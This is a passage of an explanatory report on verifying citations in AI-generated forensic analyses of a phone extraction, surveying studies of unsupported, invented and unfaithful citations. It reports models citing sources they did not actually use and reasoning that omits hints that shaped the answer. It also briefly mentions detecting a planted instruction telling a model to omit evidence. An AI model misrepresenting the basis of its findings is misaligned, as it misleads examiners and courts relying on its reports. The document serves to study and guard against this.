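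On the LG phone, 39 of the 48 substantive claims (81.25%) were unsupported or contradicted. The models often turned technical details into findings, although a file or timestamp alone doesn't show who used a phone or why. Llama came closest to following the restriction, since 17 of its 20 claims had no factual substance. The researchers designed this case as a stress test, so its error rate is weak evidence about ordinary investigations. Including the case also lowers the overall support rate, which was 76.05% for the public case alone.

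The study is also too small to rank the models, and with one report per model and case, it can't show how much a second run would have differed. Two of the three models were small by current standards. The reviewers were three doctoral researchers who also co-wrote the paper. Their first two sets of labels agreed on 494 of the 612 claims, or 80.7%. If both sets had the same mix of labels as the final one, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.57, which is only moderate agreement. The reviewers settled the other 118 claims by reviewing the evidence with the competing labels hidden.

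### Automatic checkers and their agreement with people

Software can do a first round of checking. An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether a statement follows from a passage. ALCE uses one called TRUE to calculate φ. The results matched people's judgements 85.1% of the time on whether a statement's citations fully supported it, and 77.6% of the time on individual citations. TRUE gives only a yes or no, so it can't distinguish an overstated claim from one with no support.

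A general language model can also judge whether a source supports a statement, using more labels. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and human judges label 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages as full, partial or no support. GPT-4o and the human judges agreed on 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" 1,211 times, compared with 2,338 times for the human judges. On another set of topics, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may have come from people deferring to the model, so Hale should label a claim before looking at the checker's answer.

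The human labels were sometimes wrong too. Another person reviewed 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the original judge disagreed, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the judge about a third of the time. Some judges had missed supporting text in the middle of a passage, while others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic.

In studies from 2026, models' agreement with people varied widely. Zhang and colleagues' judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 with two of the researchers on 70 claims. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority of three people on five kinds of citation label. But in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and the model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. Agreement rose to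 75% when one system with hard-to-interpret claims was excluded, so clearer writing may also make checking more reliable.

Some judges are too strict. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human reviewer had accepted, out of 102. The disputes were mostly about whether borderline claims were overstated.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges a harder test by altering about 60% of the claims in a long report. For example, they changed "infinite" to "finite" in a description of the Taylor series. The judges' kappas for factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across 624 claim-citation pairs. The most expensive judge cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error.

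Leung and colleagues also measured how often a judge accepts a bad citation and how often it rejects a good one. Suppose a report has 900 good claims and 100 bad ones, and a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the good claims and accepts 20% of the bad ones. It is right 93.5% of the time but leaves 20 bad claims in the report. Another judge could have the same overall accuracy and leave 50. Hale needs both rates, as in the laboratory's validation tests.

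A checker can be useful even if its detailed labels are poor. In the GANDR study, Qian and colleagues compared their auditor's judgments of 148 claims with those of two people trained in law. Of the claims the auditor flagged, 80% lacked full support, and it caught 88% of all claims that lacked it. However, its four labels agreed only weakly with the reviewers', so they are better treated as advice.

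### VeriCite

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built automatic checking into the writing process. Their system works in three stages:

1. The model answers from all the retrieved passages and cites them. TRUE checks each sentence against its citations, and the software deletes any that fail.
2. The model considers each passage separately and, if it seems useful, writes an answer from that passage alone. TRUE checks these sentences too, and the software adds the citations to those that pass.
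3. The model combines the surviving sentences into a final answer, removing repetition and merging citations.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, VeriCite raised citation F1 from 69.5 to 77.7 on the same kind of ambiguous questions. Removing TRUE's checks lowered citation F1 to 68.9 but hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. Without the second stage, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.6%.

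The improvement in citation F1 may be partly circular, because TRUE is also ALCE's standard scorer. If the researchers used that scorer unchanged, the same model filtered the sentences and graded the result. But using DeepSeek-R1 as the checker scored 79.2 on a sample of 200 questions, close to 80.1 with TRUE, so the benefit does not seem to depend on filtering and grading with the same model.

VeriCite doesn't check the final answer after rewriting it. If the model merges "Novak called at 18:32" with "Novak sent a message at 19:05" during the rewrite, it could cite K-88 for the wrong event. In a forensic report, the last check should always be of the text that people will read.

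### Checking one model with another

In VeriCite, citation F1 was 73.0 when the Llama model checked its own sentences and 80.1 when TRUE checked them. A model that misreads a timestamp when writing may well misread it again when checking. GANDR's auditor starts without seeing the writer's reasoning, so it can't simply follow the same argument, but it uses the same model and therefore has many of the same weaknesses.

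Using another company's model may not solve this. Thakur and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B the 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original human judges disagreed, and its labels were much closer to GPT-4o's than to the human judges'. Including only disagreements exaggerates the contrast, but the result suggests that the two models shared some tendencies. However, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured its own answers.

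The checker's score also becomes less reliable if the system uses it to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall as measured by TRUE. On a sample that people also judged, TRUE's score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Hale should therefore not measure a draft's quality with the checker that helped select it.

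Agreement between two models is weak evidence until someone has tested the checker on known errors. Hale can alter some claims that a person has already confirmed, for instance by changing a time, replacing K-88 with M-415 or turning "may have met" into "met". The share of altered claims that the checker accepts is an estimate of how often it would miss similar errors.

The laboratory also has to test the software that splits the text, because any claims it misses won't be checked. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 792 sentences, but only 345 passed the filter that identified claims, partly because the model often put its evidence inside the citation markers, which the software removed before looking for claims. A list of everything the filter discarded would let Hale check for lost claims.

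### Sampling claims

Even with practice, Rashkin and colleagues' reviewers took an average of 73 seconds to check a short answer. At that rate, one person would need about 41 hours to check a report with 2,000 claims. Hale should still check every claim that the main findings depend on, but can sample the rest.

Suppose the checker passes 1,800 of the remaining 2,000 claims and flags 200. Hale reads all 200 and finds that 120 are bad. Hale also reads 150 chosen at random from those that passed, and finds three bad ones. The estimated share of bad claims in each group has to be weighted by the group's size:

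*overall error rate* = Σ (*Nₕ* / *N*) × *pₕ*

Here *Nₕ* is the number of claims in group *h*, *N* is the total and *pₕ* is the share of bad claims the reviewer found in that group. The result is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%, or 7.8%. Dividing all 123 bad claims by the 350 Hale read would give 35%, which is too high because Hale deliberately oversampled the suspicious claims.

If Hale corrects the 120 flagged errors, any remaining errors are among the 1,800 claims that passed. The 95% Wilson interval for three errors in a sample of 150 is 0.7% to 5.7%, so roughly 12 to 103 of the 1,800 could contain errors. Hale may decide that this is too many and read more. The log should include the seed used to draw the sample, so that a colleague can reproduce it and see that Hale did not choose the claims by hand.

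Some studies sample the same number of claims from each of the checker's labels to get enough examples of the rare ones. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports checking 99 of a model's verdicts, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient evidence". A human expert assigned those labels to 37, 24 and 38 of the claims. The paper argues that the errors largely cancel out in the totals, although the expert found over a quarter fewer refuted claims than the model. Even perfect cancellation would not help Hale, because wrongly accepting one claim about Reed does not make up for wrongly rejecting another.

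Bad claims can also share a cause, as the laboratory's errors near midnight did. If Hale finds one of these in the sample, Hale should read every similar claim, including those the checker passed.

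## How often generated answers cite sources that do not support them

Hale's review gives an error rate for one report on one phone. Researchers have measured citation failure rates from below 1% to above 90% in search engines, news assistants, research agents and published papers. Much of this variation is because they counted different kinds of failure.

### Four kinds of failure

Each of these sentences from a draft about Reed's phone has a different fault:

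| Failure | Sentence and citation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | "Novak called Reed at 18:32" (K-108) | The phone has no item K-108 |
| A real source is wrongly identified | "Novak called Reed at 18:32" (M-412, C-23) | The call is in K-88, not M-412 |
| A real source does not support the claim | "Novak threatened Reed" (M-412, C-23) | M-412 contains only "Ten minutes away" |
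| The claim has no source | "Reed and Novak met that evening" | There is no citation |

A script can find invented items and missing citations by comparing the draft's labels with the list of items. Someone has to open the cited row to find the other failures. A reader who opens M-412 and finds no call, for example, still can't tell whether the model attached the wrong label or misread the evidence, so many studies count the two errors together.

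### Audits from 2023 to 2025

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Human reviewers judged that the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Every statement about the outside world needed a source, including obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations, possibly because some systems copied closely from the cited pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant.

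SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, used a language model to check the web sources that seven models cited in medical answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists judged 2,709 answers and found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of them. They counted unsupported claims, answers with no sources, and incorrect or uncheckable references to a source as sourcing problems. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT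 in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

One Gemini answer attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. The Radio France segment was satire, so even a correct link to it would have been a poor citation for a factual answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats a source's suitability as a separate question from whether the source exists and supports the claim.

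Legal research tools search databases of real cases, but they can still describe a case incorrectly. In a 2024 study of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, researchers at Stanford University found that 17% to 33% of answers were hallucinated. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or if a cited source did not support it, so these figures combine factual errors with citation failures.

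### Links and records that do not exist

Systems that search before they answer can now avoid most invented sources. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave AI agents unsolved biomedical questions and access to databases such as PubMed. Only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real record.

Web addresses seem to be less reliable. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the addresses cited by ten systems and found that 5% to 18% did not open. The Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had no copy of 3% to 13%, so they concluded that those pages had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few may have been real.

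Two of the ten systems were deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent but only 3.5% for OpenAI's.

This failure is also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a program that tests links and had them correct their own answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three models, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visits.

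### Invented references in papers and court filings

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used software to compare the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers with large databases. Some real references never match because of typing errors or missing records, so the researchers counted only the increase in the rate of unmatched references since before language models came into wide use. They estimated that papers from 2025 would contain 146,932 invented references, based on data up to August. By then, invented references made up 0.21% of references on the biology site bioRxiv and 1.91% of those on SSRN, a social science and law site.

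Editors and reviewers caught few of the invented references in a set of biology preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed to publication. The published versions still contained 85.3% of them.

A Lancet study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found far fewer invented references, 4,046 in about 2.5 million papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many for August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals. The methods probably explain much of the difference, since the Lancet team counted individual references it had identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from unmatched titles. Both studies found a steep rise in invented references. In the Lancet study, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

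Counts from individual conferences also rose. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references at a computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

Court filings are harder to measure. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A list of such incidents includes only those that a judge or an opponent noticed. The list can grow because more people are checking, and calculating a rate from it requires knowing how many filings were checked.

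### Real sources with the wrong details

One reference had the title and venue of a real paper, but every author was wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* counted it as invented, while Zhao and colleagues would have counted it as real because they matched only titles. Another analysis, cited in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, examined 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It classed 66% as total fabrications, but all 100 had several wrong details.

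The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of an excerpt. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. The study didn't measure whether a source supported a claim, so the 60% figure can't be compared with the results of Liu and colleagues.

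The test of ForensicLLM was also about identification. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the citation in each answer with the titles and authors of the passages the model had received, and checked random samples by hand:

| Result | Answers | Share of 2,244 |
|---|---|---|
| Title and author matched | 1,823 | 81.2% |
| Only the author matched | 119 | 5.3% |
| Only the title matched | 1 | Under 0.1% |
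| Neither matched | 300 | 13.4% |
| No citation | 1 | Under 0.1% |

The researchers' slides give 13.3% for answers with no match, but 300 of 2,244 rounds to 13.4%. The reported accuracy of 86.6% includes every answer with at least a partial match.

These figures don't show whether the papers supported the answers. A citation to any of the ten passages the model received counted as a match, even if the claim came from a different passage. The test could also count a correct citation as a mismatch if the search missed the right paper but the model had learned the citation in training.

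### Real sources that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But a language model judged that the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim or did not contain it, or if the judge was uncertain.

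That test was stricter than it may appear, because the judge compared each sentence with only one source at a time. A sentence that needs both K-88 and C-23 to support it would probably fail the comparison with each.

Fewer citations passed the factual check when the models could search longer. With a limit of two tool calls, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's passed. With a limit of 150, only 16.7% and 57.9% did, although the rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Longer searches may also have led to more detailed claims, which are harder for one page to support.

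Partial support is common. In Jeong's test, a language model judged that 37.4% of the papers that could be found fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. A model from a different family judged that 10.6% did not support it. Both models saw only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed support elsewhere in a paper. Some of the failures involved identifying the wrong source. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's efficacy and named the right trial, but attached the record number of an eye study.

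The newest models still overstate how closely a source fits. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, by giving them papers related to a research question. The systems claimed 38 times that a paper nearly matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims (68%). With so few claims, the true rate could be from 38% to 100%. Having the systems check their own claims would have removed most of the errors, since they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept nine of the 12 correct ones.

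### Claims with no source

A claim can come from good evidence and still lack a usable citation. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems in which several agents search and take notes for a final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its notes did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a citation, giving only some of the necessary ones, or relying on a note that had no source.

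Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. When AI-Q's search agent summarised several documents together, the rate was 62.0%. GPT-5 mini labelled the sentences, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 38 of 50 cases.

Revision can also remove citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of one agent's reports had no citations after the agent reviewed and revised its own drafts.

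### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Suppose a system writes ten answers with five claims each. It cites one source for each of 40 claims and none for the other ten. Four of the citations do not support their claims, leaving 14 unsupported claims spread over eight answers.

| What is counted | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Claims | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| Answers | 8 of 10 | 80% |

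All three rates are correct and describe the same text. SourceCheckup's figures differ partly because one unsupported statement makes a whole response fail.

The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' test of medical answers, quotations fully supported 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 24.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But Haiku gave an accurate quotation for only 56.5% of its claims. Among claims with an accurate quotation, Haiku scores higher, at about 44% to Opus's 38%. Counting partly supported claims as passes makes an even larger difference, raising Opus's score to 97.7%.

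Results also depend on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, and only 8.7% failed both. Both found the highest share of unsupported claims in answers about finance, so comparisons within a study may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

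Some tests, such as Das and colleagues' case with the LG phone, are meant to be difficult. Sources supported only 18.4% of the claims in Leung and colleagues' benchmark, which includes many altered claims. Hale can't tell from any of these figures how often a particular system will miscite phone records.

### Whether the rates have fallen

The best evidence of improvement comes from systems that search before answering, which appear to invent fewer sources. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of their references, compared with 0.7% in Jeong's biomedical test. The comparison is loose because the models, tools and subjects all differed. Jeong also cites a study of mathematical writing in which almost 54% of references were invented, so the low biomedical rate may not apply to other fields. Invented references have still become more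 common in published papers, probably because more authors use models without checking the results.

There is no similar evidence that sources now support claims more often. In Onweller and colleagues' test, some newer models did worse than their predecessors. GPT-5.4 passed the factual check 47.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, compared with 76.8% for Opus 4.5.

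When the BBC repeated its test of news assistants as part of the EBU study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025. Significant problems include factual errors and missing context as well as poor sourcing, so the drop does not show whether sourcing improved.

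## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A cited source can support a claim even if it had no effect on what the model wrote. The only practical way to test whether it had an effect is to change what the model reads and run it again.

### Post-rationalisation

Language models learn many facts in training and may answer from them even when given passages to read. If a model then cites a passage that happens to fit, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that fact. The text would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or from training.

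A model will have learned in training how phones usually work, though it could not have learned that Novak called Reed. Suppose Reed's phone has a settings record, S-3, showing that the messaging app stores times in UTC. The model writes "The messaging app stores times in UTC" and cites S-3. The claim is true and S-3 supports it. But storing times in UTC is common, so the model might have written the same sentence even if S-3 had shown local time, in which case the citation is unfaithful.

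Wallat and colleagues predict that if a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the statement or make the model rely on something else. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation.

### Removing parts of the evidence

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a statement. Their method has three steps:

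1. Split the input into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sources and have the model compute the probability of its original statement. Repeat this with other selections, at least 32 times in their tests.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the probability from the sources that were present.

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *wᵢvᵢ*

Here *p* is the probability of the statement, *b* is a constant, *vᵢ* is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if not, and the weight *wᵢ* is that source's score. Suppose the probability of "Novak called Reed" is 95% when K-88 is present and 5% when it is missing. K-88 then has a weight of about 5.9, while a source that makes no difference has a weight of zero. Most statements depend on only a few sources, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which is why 32 runs were enough for one input of 98 sentences.

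In tests with two small models, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, such as picking the source most similar to the statement. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Hale could use it to look for a message instructing the model to leave out Novak's calls. But the method needs the model's probabilities, so it works best with open models.

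Removing a source can also fail to reveal that the model used it. If the phone recorded the same call in two places, deleting one record might not change the model's answer. The model may also fill the gap with what it learned in training.

### Altering a value

Changing a fact in the source is a clearer test than deleting it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

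Six open models were each asked 800 questions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% for a model with half a billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, and it was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, so looking for missing citations would catch few of them.

The size of the change affects the result. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years away, but in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so Hale should make small, plausible changes, such as lowering K-88 from 95 seconds to 85.

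The test also has to change every copy of the value. An early version of the experiment left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. On a phone, a record of a call might also appear in a notification or a backup.

Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to spot claims made from memory without asking the model again. They tried software that checks whether the cited passages support each claim, but it did no better than chance. They argue that support checks can't work here because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true when the evidence is unaltered, but in this test the cited passages contained the false date and so contradicted the claim. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple search for the date would have caught all 35 claims made from memory. The result is therefore better evidence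 that this checker was weak than that support checks can't work.

ContextCite did no better than chance on the same model's claims, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues had expected it to attribute a claim from memory to no source. The most successful methods compared the probabilities the model gave the disputed value with and without the passages. But these methods mainly detected whether the model already knew the value, and fewer than half of the claims they flagged came from memory.

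The models in that study were small, but newer and larger ones may behave similarly. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that when the retrieved passages were noisy, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions mostly from what they had learned in training. That conclusion is less certain because it is based on how poorly the passages supported the answers, not on a test that altered the passages.

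### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the other prediction, that a model should not cite irrelevant material. They asked Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then added a few words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

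These rates don't show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control, in which they ran the same input without the planted words:

*attributable rate* = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited 100% of these somewhere in its answer, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. With the planted words, it cited 79% to 90%, a rate that looks bad on its own but doesn't show that the words caused the citations. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero, so the planted words explain the whole effect.

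In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

They ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on three search agents that other groups had built from it. Those groups had used reinforcement learning, which here rewarded the agents mainly for correct final answers. The table gives the results for relevant but uncited passages:

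| Questions | Passages from | Base model: citations that moved | Base model: rate | Agents: range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 12.8–14.7% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 7.5–13.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 13.6–18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 3.6–5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but the combined figure is closer to one in eight. None of the agents did significantly better than the base model, and one, R-Search, did three percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so a small improvement is still possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, though their developers had trained them to search. Still,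 they are unlikely to have learned to cite faithfully, since nothing in their training rewarded it.

The test measures how easily a citation moves, which is not quite the same as how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may have used the Ledger article both times and chosen the wrong label the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains the planted words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often that explanation applied.

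### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation, a technique called activation patching.

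*score* = (*patched* − *corrupted*) / (*clean* − *corrupted*)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. *Clean* is the run with the relevant document, *corrupted* is the run with the irrelevant one, and *patched* is the corrupted run after the copying. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the citation, and 0 means they had no effect.

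No single component controlled the decision. In its early layers, the model seemed to mark a name that appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda". Later layers combined this with other signals. The internal values at the answer itself, such as "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, although one might expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

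When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components they had identified, this restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests that the model can choose an answer and a citation by partly separate processes, but they did not trace how it produced the answer, so they could not show how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with a single document at a time. If other models match names in the same way, the phone number ending in 4471 could cause problems because it might appear in dozens of rows.

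### Written reasoning as a trace

With an open model, Hale can read all the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A line such as "K-88 is at 17:32 UTC, so 18:32 for Reed" looks like a record of how the model reached its finding.

Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it*. They ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 60 times on four forensic tasks and graded the results by hand. The reasoning averaged 0.91 out of 1 and the answers 0.70, but higher reasoning scores were not associated with higher answer scores. When the model analysed commands from a suspect's laptop, it often gave an answer at the start of its reasoning and then looked for evidence.

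In another task, the model had to decide whether a timeline confirmed a suspected data theft. The evidence was inconclusive, but the prompt required a yes or no. The model's reasoning included the uncertainty but its answer did not, which would have misled an examiner who read only the answer. Michelet and colleagues recommend using the reasoning to help check an answer, but advise against presenting it as the explanation, especially in court.

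Reasoning can also leave out something that affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models by giving them hints. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The exact rates are unreliable, because a different judging method raised one model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. Even if the reasoning mentions only K-88, then, the model may have copied the claim from Hale's question.

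*RFEval* (2026) notes that faithful reasoning has no agreed definition. It proposes checking whether the reasoning is consistent with the answer and whether replacing the reasoning changes the answer.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) applies a similar test to legal questions. Models saw the same contract twice, each time with a question about a different obligation. The correct answer differed between the two questions in 12 cases, but the models changed their answers in only 50% to 67% of them. Some of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes, since the models answered only 58% to 77% of the contract questions correctly. In another test, replacing the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed the answer in at most 21.7% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the models ignored the precedent, because the rest of the text may have been enough to answer the question.

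### Whether unfaithful citations matter

One can reasonably argue for checking only whether the source supports the claim. A human examiner might suspect from experience that Novak had called, and only then look for the row. Nobody can observe the examiner's thinking either, but the finding is just as strong if K-88 and C-23 support it.

The argument against this is that when a model cites a source it did not use, outside knowledge looks like evidence from the phone. The model may give its usual answer for a phone where that answer is wrong. A lawyer can also question a human examiner about the assumptions behind a finding, but a model's account of its assumptions may be unreliable.

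Suppose a second phone has the same rows as Reed's, but S-3 shows that its messaging app stores local time. The model ignores S-3 and treats the times as UTC on both phones:

| | Reed's phone | Second phone |
|---|---|---|
| Time format in S-3 | UTC | Local time |
| M-412, stored as 18:05 | Model gives 19:05, which is right | Model gives 19:05, but the right time is 18:05 |
| M-415, stored as 23:40 on 14 March | Model correctly leaves it out | Model wrongly leaves it out |

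If the draft includes the sentence "The messaging app stores times in UTC" and cites S-3, support checking catches the error. Hale opens S-3, sees that it shows local time and rejects the claim.

But the draft may contain only the list of contacts. Hale might then open M-412, see 18:05, add an hour out of habit and approve the wrong time. M-415 is even easier to miss, because the draft doesn't cite it.

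Abbas and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's existing knowledge makes this kind of error more likely. The 7-billion-parameter model repeated the original value despite the altered passages in 29 of 220 cases (13.2%) when it could produce that value without any passages, and in 6 of 205 (2.9%) when it couldn't. Hale should therefore worry more about general facts, such as how an app stores times, than about private ones, such as who called Reed.

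An answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. When the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated 1967 and cited the altered passages. The largest Qwen model often reported the false date but warned that the source looked wrong, which is more useful. Hale would want the same warning if S-3 showed an unusual setting, because the record might be faulty.

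For a single finding, support matters more than faithfulness if someone has also checked the assumptions and looked for omissions. A laboratory deciding whether to trust a system on phones it has not yet analysed should give more weight to faithfulness. Hale can test faithfulness by changing S-3 to local time in a labelled copy of the evidence and running the model again. If M-415 does not appear in the new list for 14 March, the laboratory should not rely on the model to account for how a phone stores its times.

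## Reviewing, reporting and disclosing the analysis

Hale signs the report about Reed's phone and will have to answer for it in court, however much of it a model wrote. Before signing, Hale needs someone else to try to reach the same finding independently. Hale then has to explain in the report what the model did and how people checked its work.

### Independent re-examination

A second examiner, Osei, receives the phone extraction, its hash and the question about Novak, but not the model's answer, Hale's list or the draft report. Osei parses the extraction, preferably with a different tool, lists every contact on 14 March and adds the list to the log. The two examiners compare their lists only after Osei's is in the log.

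A reviewer who starts from the draft can check its contents but has little reason to look for what it leaves out. That kind of review would have approved the Snapchat query that missed 96% of the relevant messages. Osei could also miss things by putting the same question to the same model, so the re-examination should use another method.

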